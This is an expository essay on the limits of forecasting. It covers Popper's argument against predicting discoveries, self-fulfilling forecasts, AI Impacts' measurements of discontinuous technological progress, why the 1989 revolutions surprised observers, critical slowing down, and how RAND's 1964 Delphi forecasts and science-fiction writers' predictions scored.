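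In 1914 nobody could have specified how an atomic bomb would work, because nobody knew of the neutron, or that uranium could split, or that a rare form of it would split much more easily. People could imagine cities destroyed by such a bomb, but they could not have arrived at these facts by imagination. A government would have needed the same facts to act early, for example by buying up uranium, which in the 1930s was mainly useful for colouring glass and pottery.

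### Popper's argument

Karl Popper thought that logic alone sets a limit to forecasts of this kind. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he was arguing against "historicists" such as Karl Marx, who claimed to have found the laws by which history unfolds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, follows Popper's own summary, which has five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
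2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of human history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, which aims at such a theory, fails.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper argued for it by saying that if knowledge really grows, people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a proof, and said he had worked out a formal one elsewhere. *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains that the formal proof aims to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a computer asked to print today the answer it will reach tomorrow would first have to do tomorrow's calculation, and would finish too late for the result to count as a prediction. Popper thought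 the same was true of a whole society of scientists.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument its best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel in the future because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because explaining the concept is already part of inventing it.

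The Frisch-Peierls memorandum fits the claim that describing an invention in advance amounts to inventing it, since it both forecast a weapon and gave the first sound outline of how to build one. Wells's novel is a counterexample, because he described what an atomic bomb would do without knowing how to make one, and his readers understood him. The wheel is an unusual example because describing a wheel more or less explains how to make one, but a doctor can describe a cure for a disease by what it would do for the patient.

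Peter Urbach asked in a 1978 paper whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. Critics have concentrated on a gap in Popper's reasoning: one can predict that people will discover something, or roughly when, without knowing what they will find.

Rutherford himself made a better prediction in 1920, when he suggested that the nucleus might contain a neutral particle about as heavy as a proton and described how it would pass through matter. Chadwick, who worked in his laboratory, searched for it on and off for twelve years before finding the neutron. Popper could correctly answer that Rutherford had only a conjecture in 1920 and that the knowledge came in 1932. But forecasters assign probabilities to conjectures, and they can give one a 30% chance without knowing that it is true.

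Falling costs are a harder case for Popper. The price of solar modules in 2023 was well inside the range forecast from data up to 2013. Engineers brought the price down partly by learning things that nobody knew in 2013, so it was possible to forecast the effect of that knowledge without knowing its content. Thomas Malthus, whom McDonough uses to illustrate the argument, expected population to outrun the food supply. He could not have known how farmers would raise their yields, but he could have asked how much yields had risen in the past and allowed for a further rise.

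Step 3 also claims more than the earlier steps support, because some things remain predictable if knowledge influences history strongly but not completely. Popper accepted that his argument ruled out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences the outcome, and that economists could predict what would follow under stated conditions.

Popper's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew, though still an important one. Working out the content of a discovery in advance would amount to making the discovery, so nobody can make forecasts that depend on that content beforehand. In 1933 a careful person might have given large-scale atomic energy a 5% chance of arriving by 1950, but could not have predicted that it would make uranium mines in the Belgian Congo strategically valuable.

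### Predictions that change what they predict

Popper also worried that a prediction can affect the event it is about. He called this the "Oedipus effect", after the king in the Greek myth whose parents abandon him because of a prophecy and so help to bring it about. *The self-fulfilling prophecy and the sciences of man* (2019) quotes his autobiography, in which he says he once thought the effect separated the social from the natural sciences, until he noticed that expectations play a part in biology too. The article argues that the difference is people's ability to respond deliberately, as when a student hears that she will fail an exam and starts to work. McDonough describes Marx as a victim of this, because publishing his account of capitalism's weaknesses gave capitalists a chance to correct them.

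Predictions about atomic energy repeatedly influenced the people who worked on it. Szilard had read Wells's novel the year before he thought of the chain reaction, and it was one reason he wanted his patent kept secret. Rutherford's discouraging remark started him thinking about how to prove it wrong. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum because they feared that Germany would build a bomb, though the German project never came close. The memorandum helped to persuade Britain, and later the United States, to start serious work.

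This does not make public prediction impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and independently Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose that publishing a forecast of a candidate's vote share, $p$, makes some of her supporters stay at home, so that her actual share is

$$f(p) = 0.70 - 0.30\,p.$$

If the pollster announces 70%, the candidate gets 49%, but if he announces 53.8%, she gets 53.8%. Whenever the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, there is at least one forecast that matches the result.

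For some warnings, a forecaster has no accurate number to publish. Suppose a government acts against a danger only if forecasters put its probability above 50%, and that acting lowers the probability from 80% to 10%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high, and any forecast of 50% or less is too low. Even in the smooth case, the forecaster needs to know how people will react. For a discovery as unfamiliar as fission, she would have had very little basis for judging that.

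### How often do trends jump?

A statistician can ignore what was discovered and count how often discoveries have made a trend jump. Grace (2015) uses tree stumps to illustrate the 1945 jump in explosive power. A quantity of explosive that would have blown up one stump in the year 800 could have blown up more than three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts looked for other cases because they wanted to know whether AI might progress in a similar leap. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how they collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have caused a jump, from social media, from readers offered a bounty, and from image searches for abrupt graphs. They then looked for measurements, finishing 38 trends and leaving around fifty suggestions unexamined or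 unfinished.

They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the old record is $x_0$, the new one is $x_1$, the earlier rate is $r$ a year and $t$ years have passed between the two records, the size of the discontinuity is

$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - t.$$

In their example, a measure that has been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For trends that grow by a percentage, they use logarithms. They call a jump "large" if it is more than 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

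For explosives, the measure is how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram. It rose from about 0.5 in the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942, and the Nagasaki bomb reached about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. The jump is therefore

$$\frac{\ln(4500/1.85)}{\ln(1.85/0.5)/1142} \approx 6{,}800 \text{ years}.$$

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that caused large, robust jumps. The sizes below are from AI Impacts' data, rounded:

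| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once | New record as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 | 5 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 6,800 | 2,400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 | 32 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 | 78 |
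| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | 35 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | 5 to 6 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 350 | 4 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 230 | 2.5 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | 2.7 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | 130 | 1.9 |

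Nuclear weapons rank second in the years of earlier progress they equalled, and first by a very wide margin in how many times they exceeded the previous best. The pyramid ranks above them in years only because buildings had been getting taller so slowly.

The number of years also depends heavily on the curve the researcher draws. If explosives had been improving along a straight line instead of by a steady percentage, the same bomb would represent 3.8 million years of progress. The *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of a steady-percentage trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that bends upwards more sharply and fits the earlier ships well.

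Whether the atomic bomb was a sudden advance also depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, the first bombs cost about $16,800 for the equivalent of a ton of TNT, or $111,000 with development included, while a ton of actual TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb. The same study attributes the jump in power to the gap between nuclear and chemical energy, not to the chain reaction. Rutherford and Soddy had found that gap by 1903, so a forecaster could have known for forty years that any jump would be enormous, without knowing when or whether it would come.

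Some of the other jumps were easier to foresee. Grace points out that a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone watching rockets improve faster than aircraft could have predicted that the speed record would jump once rockets had the range.

### A base rate for jumps

On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. If that rate were constant, the chance of at least one in a given trend over $n$ years would be

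$$1 - 0.999^n,$$

or 1% over a decade and nearly 10% over a century. For someone following 38 independent trends, the chance that at least one would jump within ten years is about 32%. Real trends overlap, however, and three of AI Impacts' 38 concern speed across the Atlantic.

The rate is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2015) calls its frequencies a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The frequencies also vary widely with the kind of measure. When less clear-cut cases are included, the 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged two large jumps each, while the six in how well a product did its main job had none. Grace suspects that measures few people are trying to improve may jump more easily, though she had not tested this.

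With those limits, the rate is useful as a check on extreme forecasts. An explosives expert in 1933 who relied on it would have given a large jump by 1945 a probability of about 1.2%. His penalty under the logarithmic rule would have been 6.4 bits, which is large but finite. Seven of the ten events had happened by 1933, so somebody could have compiled a rough version of the rate at the time.

The study also found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A forecaster who sees a discontinuity should therefore be slow to assume that progress will return to its old pace.

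But the rate can't be used to predict which trend will jump or when, and it doesn't cover developments that nobody was measuring. It also stops being the right estimate once a forecaster learns something more specific. By the spring of 1939, physicists knew that uranium splits and releases extra neutrons, so a forecaster who still put the chance of a jump in explosives at 0.1% a year would have been ignoring the best evidence available.

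## The revolutions of 1989: why some sudden changes give little warning

In the spring of 1939 physicists could measure how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, but nobody had a comparable measurement for East Germany in 1989. The communist government celebrated the country's fortieth anniversary on 7 October and opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November. By the end of the year the communist parties of Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania had lost their monopoly on power or were giving it up.

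Hardly anyone had expected the revolutions of 1989. The Soviet Politburo did not even discuss Germany on the day the Wall opened, according to The New York Review of Books. The journalist Ascherson, looking back in *1989* (2009), is amazed at how long people in the West took to see what was happening. In February and March 1990 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. The economist Timur Kuran had arranged for the question and discusses the survey in *Now out of Never* (1991). Only 5% said yes, another 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said that the revolution had surprised them completely. Even the 5% is probably too high because of hindsight bias.

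Pollsters had been asking West Germans since 1951 whether they expected a united Germany in the foreseeable future. *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, from German History in Documents and Images, reports that 43% did in 1953 and only 7% in 1983. The figure was 23% in 1989, when reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union had raised hopes. Germany reunified in October 1990. People had imagined reunification for decades but underrated its likelihood. Some later events were much harder to imagine. In *What do you think led to the unrest in East Germany?*, the historian Gale Stokes asks who in 1985 could have pictured an independent Slovakia as a member of the European Union, which did not yet exist.

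### Two people who expected a collapse

In his 1969 essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted that the regime would be too rigid to reform and would fight a long war with China, probably starting in the second half of the 1970s. He thought the non-Russian peoples would then break away, Eastern Europe would escape Soviet control, and Germany would reunite. The Soviet Union did break up along national lines, but in December 1991, and the war with China never happened.

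Around 1980, the American sociologist Randall Collins used a theory of how empires grow and shrink to predict that the Soviet empire would break up, and he published the prediction in 1986. The Soviet Union had fewer people and far less wealth than its rivals, faced enemies on several sides, and was paying to hold territory far from its centre. Collins's theory described change over decades, so it gave him no reason to expect these strains to break up the empire in 1989 rather than 2009.

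Neither case is strong evidence that the collapse was predictable. Amalrik was wrong about the main cause, and people remember these two forecasts because the Soviet Union fell. Judging Collins's method would require knowing how many other states looked overstretched by his criteria but survived. Still, both men identified real weaknesses, and a forecaster who had read them would have had good reason to give a collapse more than a negligible probability.

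### Hidden preferences

Kuran had published a theory of such surprises in April 1989, seven months before the Wall opened. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, began with older revolutions. In a speech in Switzerland early in 1917, Lenin predicted that his own generation would die before revolution came to Russia. It came within weeks. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly promising the fall of the Shah of Iran while telling close associates that the Shah would survive. (These examples can't show how often revolutions come as a surprise, because Kuran deliberately left out the ones that people saw coming.)

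His explanation is that people who dislike a government usually hide it, a habit he calls *preference falsification*. Let $x$ be how strongly someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let $S$ be the share of people she expects to support it openly. She joins the opposition when

$$F(S) + N(x) > f(1-S) + N(1-x).$$

Here $F$ and $f$ are the rewards of being known as a supporter of the opposition and of the government, respectively, and each grows with the number of people on that side. $N$ is the satisfaction of saying something close to what she believes. The value of a better government doesn't appear in the formula, because one person's support has almost no effect on whether the revolution succeeds.

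As $S$ rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. Each person therefore has a *threshold*, the level of open opposition at which she will join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had introduced the idea in an article on collective behaviour (Granovetter 1978). One of his examples is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so cautious people wait until many others have joined.

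Kuran's best-known illustration has ten people. In the two versions below, the thresholds are percentages of the group, and only the second person's is different:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, first version (%) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Threshold, second version (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

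In the first version, person 1 protests whatever anyone else does. That makes 10%, but nobody else will join until 20% are protesting, so she stays alone. In the second version, 10% is enough for person 2. The two of them make 20%, which brings in person 3, and the protest grows one person at a time until it reaches 90%, with only person 10 staying out.

If $G(p)$ is the share of people whose threshold is no higher than $p$, the share protesting in each round follows from the share in the round before:

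$$p_{t+1} = G(p_t).$$

The protest stops growing when $G(p) = p$, which happens at 10% in the first version and 90% in the second.

Something like this seems to have happened in Leipzig, where opponents of the East German government marched on Mondays. About 70,000 people came on 9 October 1989, and the police unexpectedly held back. About 120,000 came a week later, and perhaps 300,000 the week after that.

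### Why the date is so hard to predict

An observer who polled the ten people about their discontent would learn very little. The average threshold is 47% in the first version and 46% in the second. In a third group, one person has a threshold of 0% and the other nine have thresholds of 20%. The average there is only 18%, so the members are much readier to rebel, but the protest still stops at one person.

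Small differences in thresholds can also change the outcome in larger groups. Granovetter considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 people. If the standard deviation is 12.2, the riot stops at about six people. If it is 12.3, nearly everyone joins. Even a researcher who already knew the mean would need honest answers from nearly 30,000 people, drawn from a larger population with the same distribution, to measure the standard deviation that precisely with 95% confidence. In a dictatorship, she could not count on honest answers even from a much smaller sample.

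Kuran also proposed a measure of how explosive a situation is, called *revolutionary potential*. It takes the jump in open opposition that a revolution would bring, subtracts the jump in *expected* opposition needed to start it, and divides the result by the largest jump possible. In one of his examples, a revolution starts only if people believe that half the population supports the opposition, and open support then settles at 80%, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In another, a belief that 20% support it is enough and everyone ends up joining, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Open opposition is zero in both before the revolution, so outsiders could not tell the two countries apart by counting protesters.

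Countries also influence one another. Each successful revolution made protest look less dangerous in neighbouring countries, and *Now out of never* notes that each took less time than the one before. Laplace's rule of succession gives a regime that has lasted forty years a 1 in 42 chance of falling in the next year. If six such regimes were independent, the chance of all six falling in the same year would be about 1 in 5.5 billion. A forecaster using base rates for single countries might therefore have been reasonable about any one of them and still have been badly wrong about the group.

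### Can Kuran's claim be tested?

Kuran predicted from this theory that revolutions will keep surprising people. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) accepts that a theory that accurately predicted revolutions, including their timing, would refute this. The *American Journal of Sociology* printed the article next to one by Collins on the Soviet collapse. The two articles conflict less than they may appear to, since Collins claimed to have foreseen the collapse and Kuran's argument is mostly about the date.

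A long run of surprises would fit Kuran's theory, but it would also fit the simpler idea that political scientists are bad at forecasting, so the theory's mechanism needs separate evidence. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, describe how observers often see opinion change very fast and infer that people must have been hiding their views. If the speed of a revolution is the only evidence of hidden preferences, using hidden preferences to explain that speed is circular.

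There is better evidence for 1989. The East European governments ran confidential opinion surveys, and those that later became available show more doubt about socialism than people expressed in public, with confidence falling sharply after 1985. Secret ballots also provide evidence of private views. In Poland's partly free election of June 1989, the opposition movement Solidarity won every seat it was allowed to contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. Ross and Wang also cite experiments by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues around the 2016 US election, which suggest that Donald Trump's success made people more willing to express anti-immigrant views openly. These findings support the idea that people hide their views and stop when they learn that others agree, but they do not show that thresholds decided the timing.

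A rival explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks in 1989, after they had crushed revolts in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Someone who had known in advance that he would do so could have predicted a good deal without measuring anyone's threshold. Kuran can answer that fear of Soviet tanks had kept thresholds high. That is plausible, but a theory that can accommodate any cause by describing it as a change in thresholds doesn't help a forecaster decide which causes to watch. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) similarly argues that important things were lost when writers extended these models from Granovetter's rioters to the Arab Spring.

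### Forecasting which countries are at risk

Other researchers tried to estimate which countries were in danger, without predicting exact dates. The best-known attempt came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics that the CIA began funding in 1994. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published its model, which used only four inputs: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Regime type mattered most, and partial democracies split into hostile factions were at the greatest risk. Using data from 1955 to 2003, the model could distinguish, two years ahead, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80% accuracy.

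That is impressive for four inputs, but the model produces many false alarms because instability is rare. If 3 of 160 countries are about to become unstable, and the model classifies 80% of both the unstable and the stable countries correctly, it will flag two or three of the unstable countries and about 31 of the 157 stable ones. A flagged country then has roughly a 7% chance of becoming unstable. That may be enough to help decide where to send more diplomats, but it is not enough to predict a revolution.

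In 2020 Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth and colleagues found that the model's accuracy had peaked in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used to check the model, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which overthrew several long-lived autocracies, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time, so this is another structural break.

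The task force's model would have been little help in 1989 because it did not count a peaceful move to democracy as instability. In a 2017 study, Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder tried to forecast mass nonviolent uprisings from measures of grievances, economic development and political opportunity. Their forecasts for 2011 and 2012 had mixed results, and the two researchers suggested that the choices of the people involved may matter more than a country's circumstances.

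Current forecasting contests mostly concern war, for which there are monthly counts of deaths. VIEWS, a forecasting project based in Uppsala and Oslo, asked researchers to predict changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict in African countries between October 2020 and March 2021. A simple combination of the fifteen teams' models did better than the average single model. The second VIEWS contest, covering July 2024 to June 2025, asked for the probabilities of different death tolls instead of a single figure. This suits the problem better because planners want to know about the small chance of a very large war.

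Many of these models' correct predictions are that violence will continue where it has recently occurred. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem" of conflict prediction. They look for early signs in the changing subjects of millions of newspaper articles, and they argue that even an imperfect warning can be useful because wars cost so much more than most efforts to prevent them. East Germany in 1989 would have been a hard case of this kind, made harder because the government controlled the newspapers.

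### Slower recovery near a tipping point

A forecaster might do better by looking at how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. A ball in a steep valley, for example, rolls back quickly after a push. As the valley gets shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and once the valley disappears, it rolls away. This increase in recovery time is called *critical slowing down*.

Let $y$ be the distance from the resting point and $\lambda$ the rate of recovery. Near the resting point,

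$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -\lambda y + \text{noise}.$$

If random noise of constant strength $\sigma$ keeps disturbing the system and someone measures it once a month, with $\lambda$ also per month, then

$$\text{correlation between one month and the next} = e^{-\lambda}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}.$$

As $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance becomes ten times as large. An observer can therefore look for both changes in ordinary data without knowing where the tipping point is.

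The method has worked in lakes. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues added largemouth bass to a small American lake over three years, until the bass dominated its food web. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. In a later experiment, Michael Pace and colleagues fertilized a lake to cause a bloom of algae and stopped as soon as the indicators crossed limits set in advance. The algae declined, while another lake, which they kept fertilizing, had a large bloom. These are strong tests because the researchers set the rule beforehand and had other lakes for comparison. But they knew what kind of change to expect and could take measurements as often as they liked.

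The Atlantic overturning circulation lacks these advantages. Its currents carry warm water north and help keep north-western Europe mild. In 2021 Niklas Boers reported signs that its recovery was slowing. Two years later Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used about 150 years of sea-surface temperatures to estimate that it would collapse around 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so the temperatures served as a stand-in, and the early temperature records are patchy. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami, Boers and colleagues applied the same approach to other temperature records and stand-ins, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that the uncertainties are too large to predict when the circulation will tip. The risk may well be serious, but the Ditlevsens' range left out most of the uncertainty.

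Granovetter's crowd shows the same slowing, in theory. With a standard deviation of 10, each extra rioter draws in about 0.2 others in the next round, so a small disturbance soon dies out. At 12.2, close to the tipping point, each draws in about 0.9, and the disturbance lingers. A secret police force that recorded how long small protests lasted might therefore get some warning. Kuran's ten-person example would give no warning, because the lone protester stays alone until person 2's threshold drops, and then nearly everybody joins.

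### Sornette's case for diagnosis

In *Mastering Uncertainty*, the physicist Didier Sornette (2025) argues that people give up on prediction too easily. He compares the forecaster to a doctor, who can't name the day a patient will fall ill but can recognize the symptoms that call for treatment. He classes the worst financial crashes as "dragon-kings", extreme events that come from an identifiable process, rather than as black swans. In markets, the process is that rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further. On his account, the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 all followed accelerating growth and increasingly synchronized markets. He also reports that his group warned in advance of major falls in the Chinese stock market and, in a paper posted in June 2005, of the 2006 peak in American house prices.

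A dated warning is good evidence that he saw something. It is less clear how much the general theory contributed. Sornette describes growing fluctuations as a universal sign of an approaching transition, but he also writes that volatility before the great crashes was often stable or falling. If both count as symptoms, an investor can't learn much from volatility. The successes he lists also need to be compared with all the warnings his group has given, including any that no crash followed. In 2009 the group began an experiment along these lines, recording forecasts of when particular bubbles would end and analysing them afterwards.

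His work on industrial disasters bears more directly on 1989. With Dmitry Chernov he examined more than 500 disasters and found that people had often known of the danger but kept it from those who could act. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that cold weather damaged the rubber seals in its rockets, and managers launched it at 2°C anyway. Eastern Europe's rulers also had information, from confidential surveys. Each issue of the Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers not to show it even to friends and acquaintances. But leaders who could read such surveys did not foresee the revolutions either. Some thought reform would win people back, and others did not realize how quickly private discontent could turn into open opposition.

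## RAND's 1964 expert survey and the science fiction writers: long-range forecasts scored

In 1963 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer began surveying experts about the next fifty years. They were working for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that did much of its work for the US military. Enough time has passed to check the experts' forecasts, along with the predictions that futurists and science fiction writers made in the same period.

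### The Delphi method

Experts in a meeting may defer to a famous colleague, follow the majority or stick to a view because they have already stated it in public. The *Delphi method*, which RAND researchers had developed, avoids this by keeping the experts apart. They fill in a series of questionnaires anonymously, and between rounds the organizers tell them how the group answered and what reasons people gave.

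Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of these were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel had four rounds, about two months apart. For the science panel they went like this:

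1. Panellists listed inventions and discoveries that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items.
2. For each item, panellists spread their probability over a series of periods. This gave each person's "50% year", the year by which she thought the item had an even chance of happening.
3. Where the panel broadly agreed, Gordon and Helmer announced the consensus and invited objections. They picked 17 of the other items, reworded some of them, and asked people with unusually early or late dates to explain.
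4. Panellists saw the majority view and the dissenters' reasons, and gave new dates.

One item was the widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change people's personalities. Dissenters argued that research had barely begun and that public hostility would cause delays. The panel's dates moved a long way:

| Round | Median 50% year | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
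| Third | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
| Fourth | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five eighths of its original width. Clearer wording and changes in who was answering may explain some of the narrowing.

Closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. The automation panel estimated when a machine would be able to score above 150 on a standard IQ test printed in English. The middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025 in the third round and from 1984 to 2000 in the fourth. No machine could do this until the 2020s, so the panel came to agree more closely on a less accurate answer. This is only one item, though, and Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, in *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice*, cite research in which Delphi groups made better forecasts than ordinary meetings.

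Experts disagreed more about events further away. If the median date was $x$ years ahead, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about

$$\tfrac{2}{3}x \text{ to } \tfrac{5}{3}x$$

years ahead. For an event expected in 2000, then 36 years away, that means 1988 to 2024.

### What the panels expected

Several of the forecasts are clear enough to compare with what happened:

| Forecast | Expected date (middle half of the answers) | Outcome |
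|---|---|---|
| Worldwide system of communication satellites | 1968 (1967–1970) | 1969 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | Did not happen |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | None by 2000 |
| Substantial control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Did not happen |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | French doctors reported the first clear success in 2000 |
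| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | 6.1 billion |

The population panel expected much slower growth than a simple extrapolation. World population was about 3.1 billion in 1963, and growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have taken it to 6.4 billion in 2000. That would have been 0.3 billion too high, while the panel's forecast was a billion too low. The panel was right that growth would slow, but expected this too early. Its figure for 2100 was about 8 billion, which the world passed in 2022.

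The space panel had the opposite problem. In 1964 the United States was spending heavily to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, and the panel expected astronauts to fly past Mars and Venus by 1984. But the government began cutting the space budget before the first Moon landing in 1969 and kept cutting it afterwards. This was a broken trend that, like the price of gold, had depended on a political decision.

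The charts for the science, automation, space and weapons panels have 136 entries in total. They include telepathy, trained dolphins and long comas as a form of time travel, but nothing like a personal computer or a mobile phone. They also omit the possibility that carbon dioxide might warm the climate, although scientists had been measuring its steady rise since 1958.

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. They had tried to overcome this by asking what the world *needed*, reasoning that needs lead to inventions. A panelist asked this might think of a new vaccine, but the question would not have helped anyone think of X-rays, which Röntgen was not looking for. The panels did suggest things that Gordon and Helmer had not thought of, such as computers that act as people's colleagues and national claims to parts of the ocean. The second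 idea largely came true in 1982, when a United Nations convention gave coastal countries rights to resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore.

### A hundred "very likely" innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they called "very likely" in the last third of the century. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that a panel of technologists and futurists later rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely. In computers and communications, however, about 80% were correct.

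For forecasts described as very likely, this is poor calibration. Suppose "very likely" means 85%, and 45 of the 100 innovations arrived. The average Brier score is then

$$0.45 \times (0.85 - 1)^2 + 0.55 \times (0.85 - 0)^2 \approx 0.41.$$

Someone who knew nothing about technology and gave every item 50% would have scored 0.25, which is much better.

The success in computing was probably due largely to the number of components on a chip, which kept doubling every couple of years. Many of the innovations on the list became possible as computing got cheaper. Other trends slowed. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than occurred, and would have underestimated change only in electronics. Some innovations also failed for lack of demand.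 Kay's example is automated grocery stores, which were technically feasible by 1998 but unwanted by shoppers.

Earlier forecasters had a similar record. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else. Forecasters were also worse at predicting the effects of new technology than the technology itself.

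The forecasting method seems to make some difference. In 2013 Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and colleagues compared technology forecasts made by different methods. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate about when something would happen, while events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen at all. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest.

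### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts, so it commissioned a follow-up from Mullins on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the project, advised against drawing major conclusions from the results, partly because the study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to some odd verdicts.

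Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that many old forecasts are too vague to grade, including several from Gordon and Helmer's study. The science panel expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true in quite different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check against the actual figure of about 370.

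Most old forecasts also lacked probabilities, and researchers rarely have a simple forecasting method to compare them with. A forecaster can be right nearly every time by predicting only easy things, so a success rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, tried a simpler test. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. On his blog, Cold Takes, he explains that he chose them because they had thought hard about future technology and their fame didn't depend on their predictions having come true.

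Arb Research scored only predictions from the nonfiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. This seems fair, because a story is not a forecast. Asimov wrote a story in which nobody would ever conquer Everest, and it appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had reached the top (Big Issue). Arb Research graded each prediction as right, wrong or unclear. Of the predictions graded right or wrong, Asimov and Clarke got a little under half right and Heinlein about a third. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

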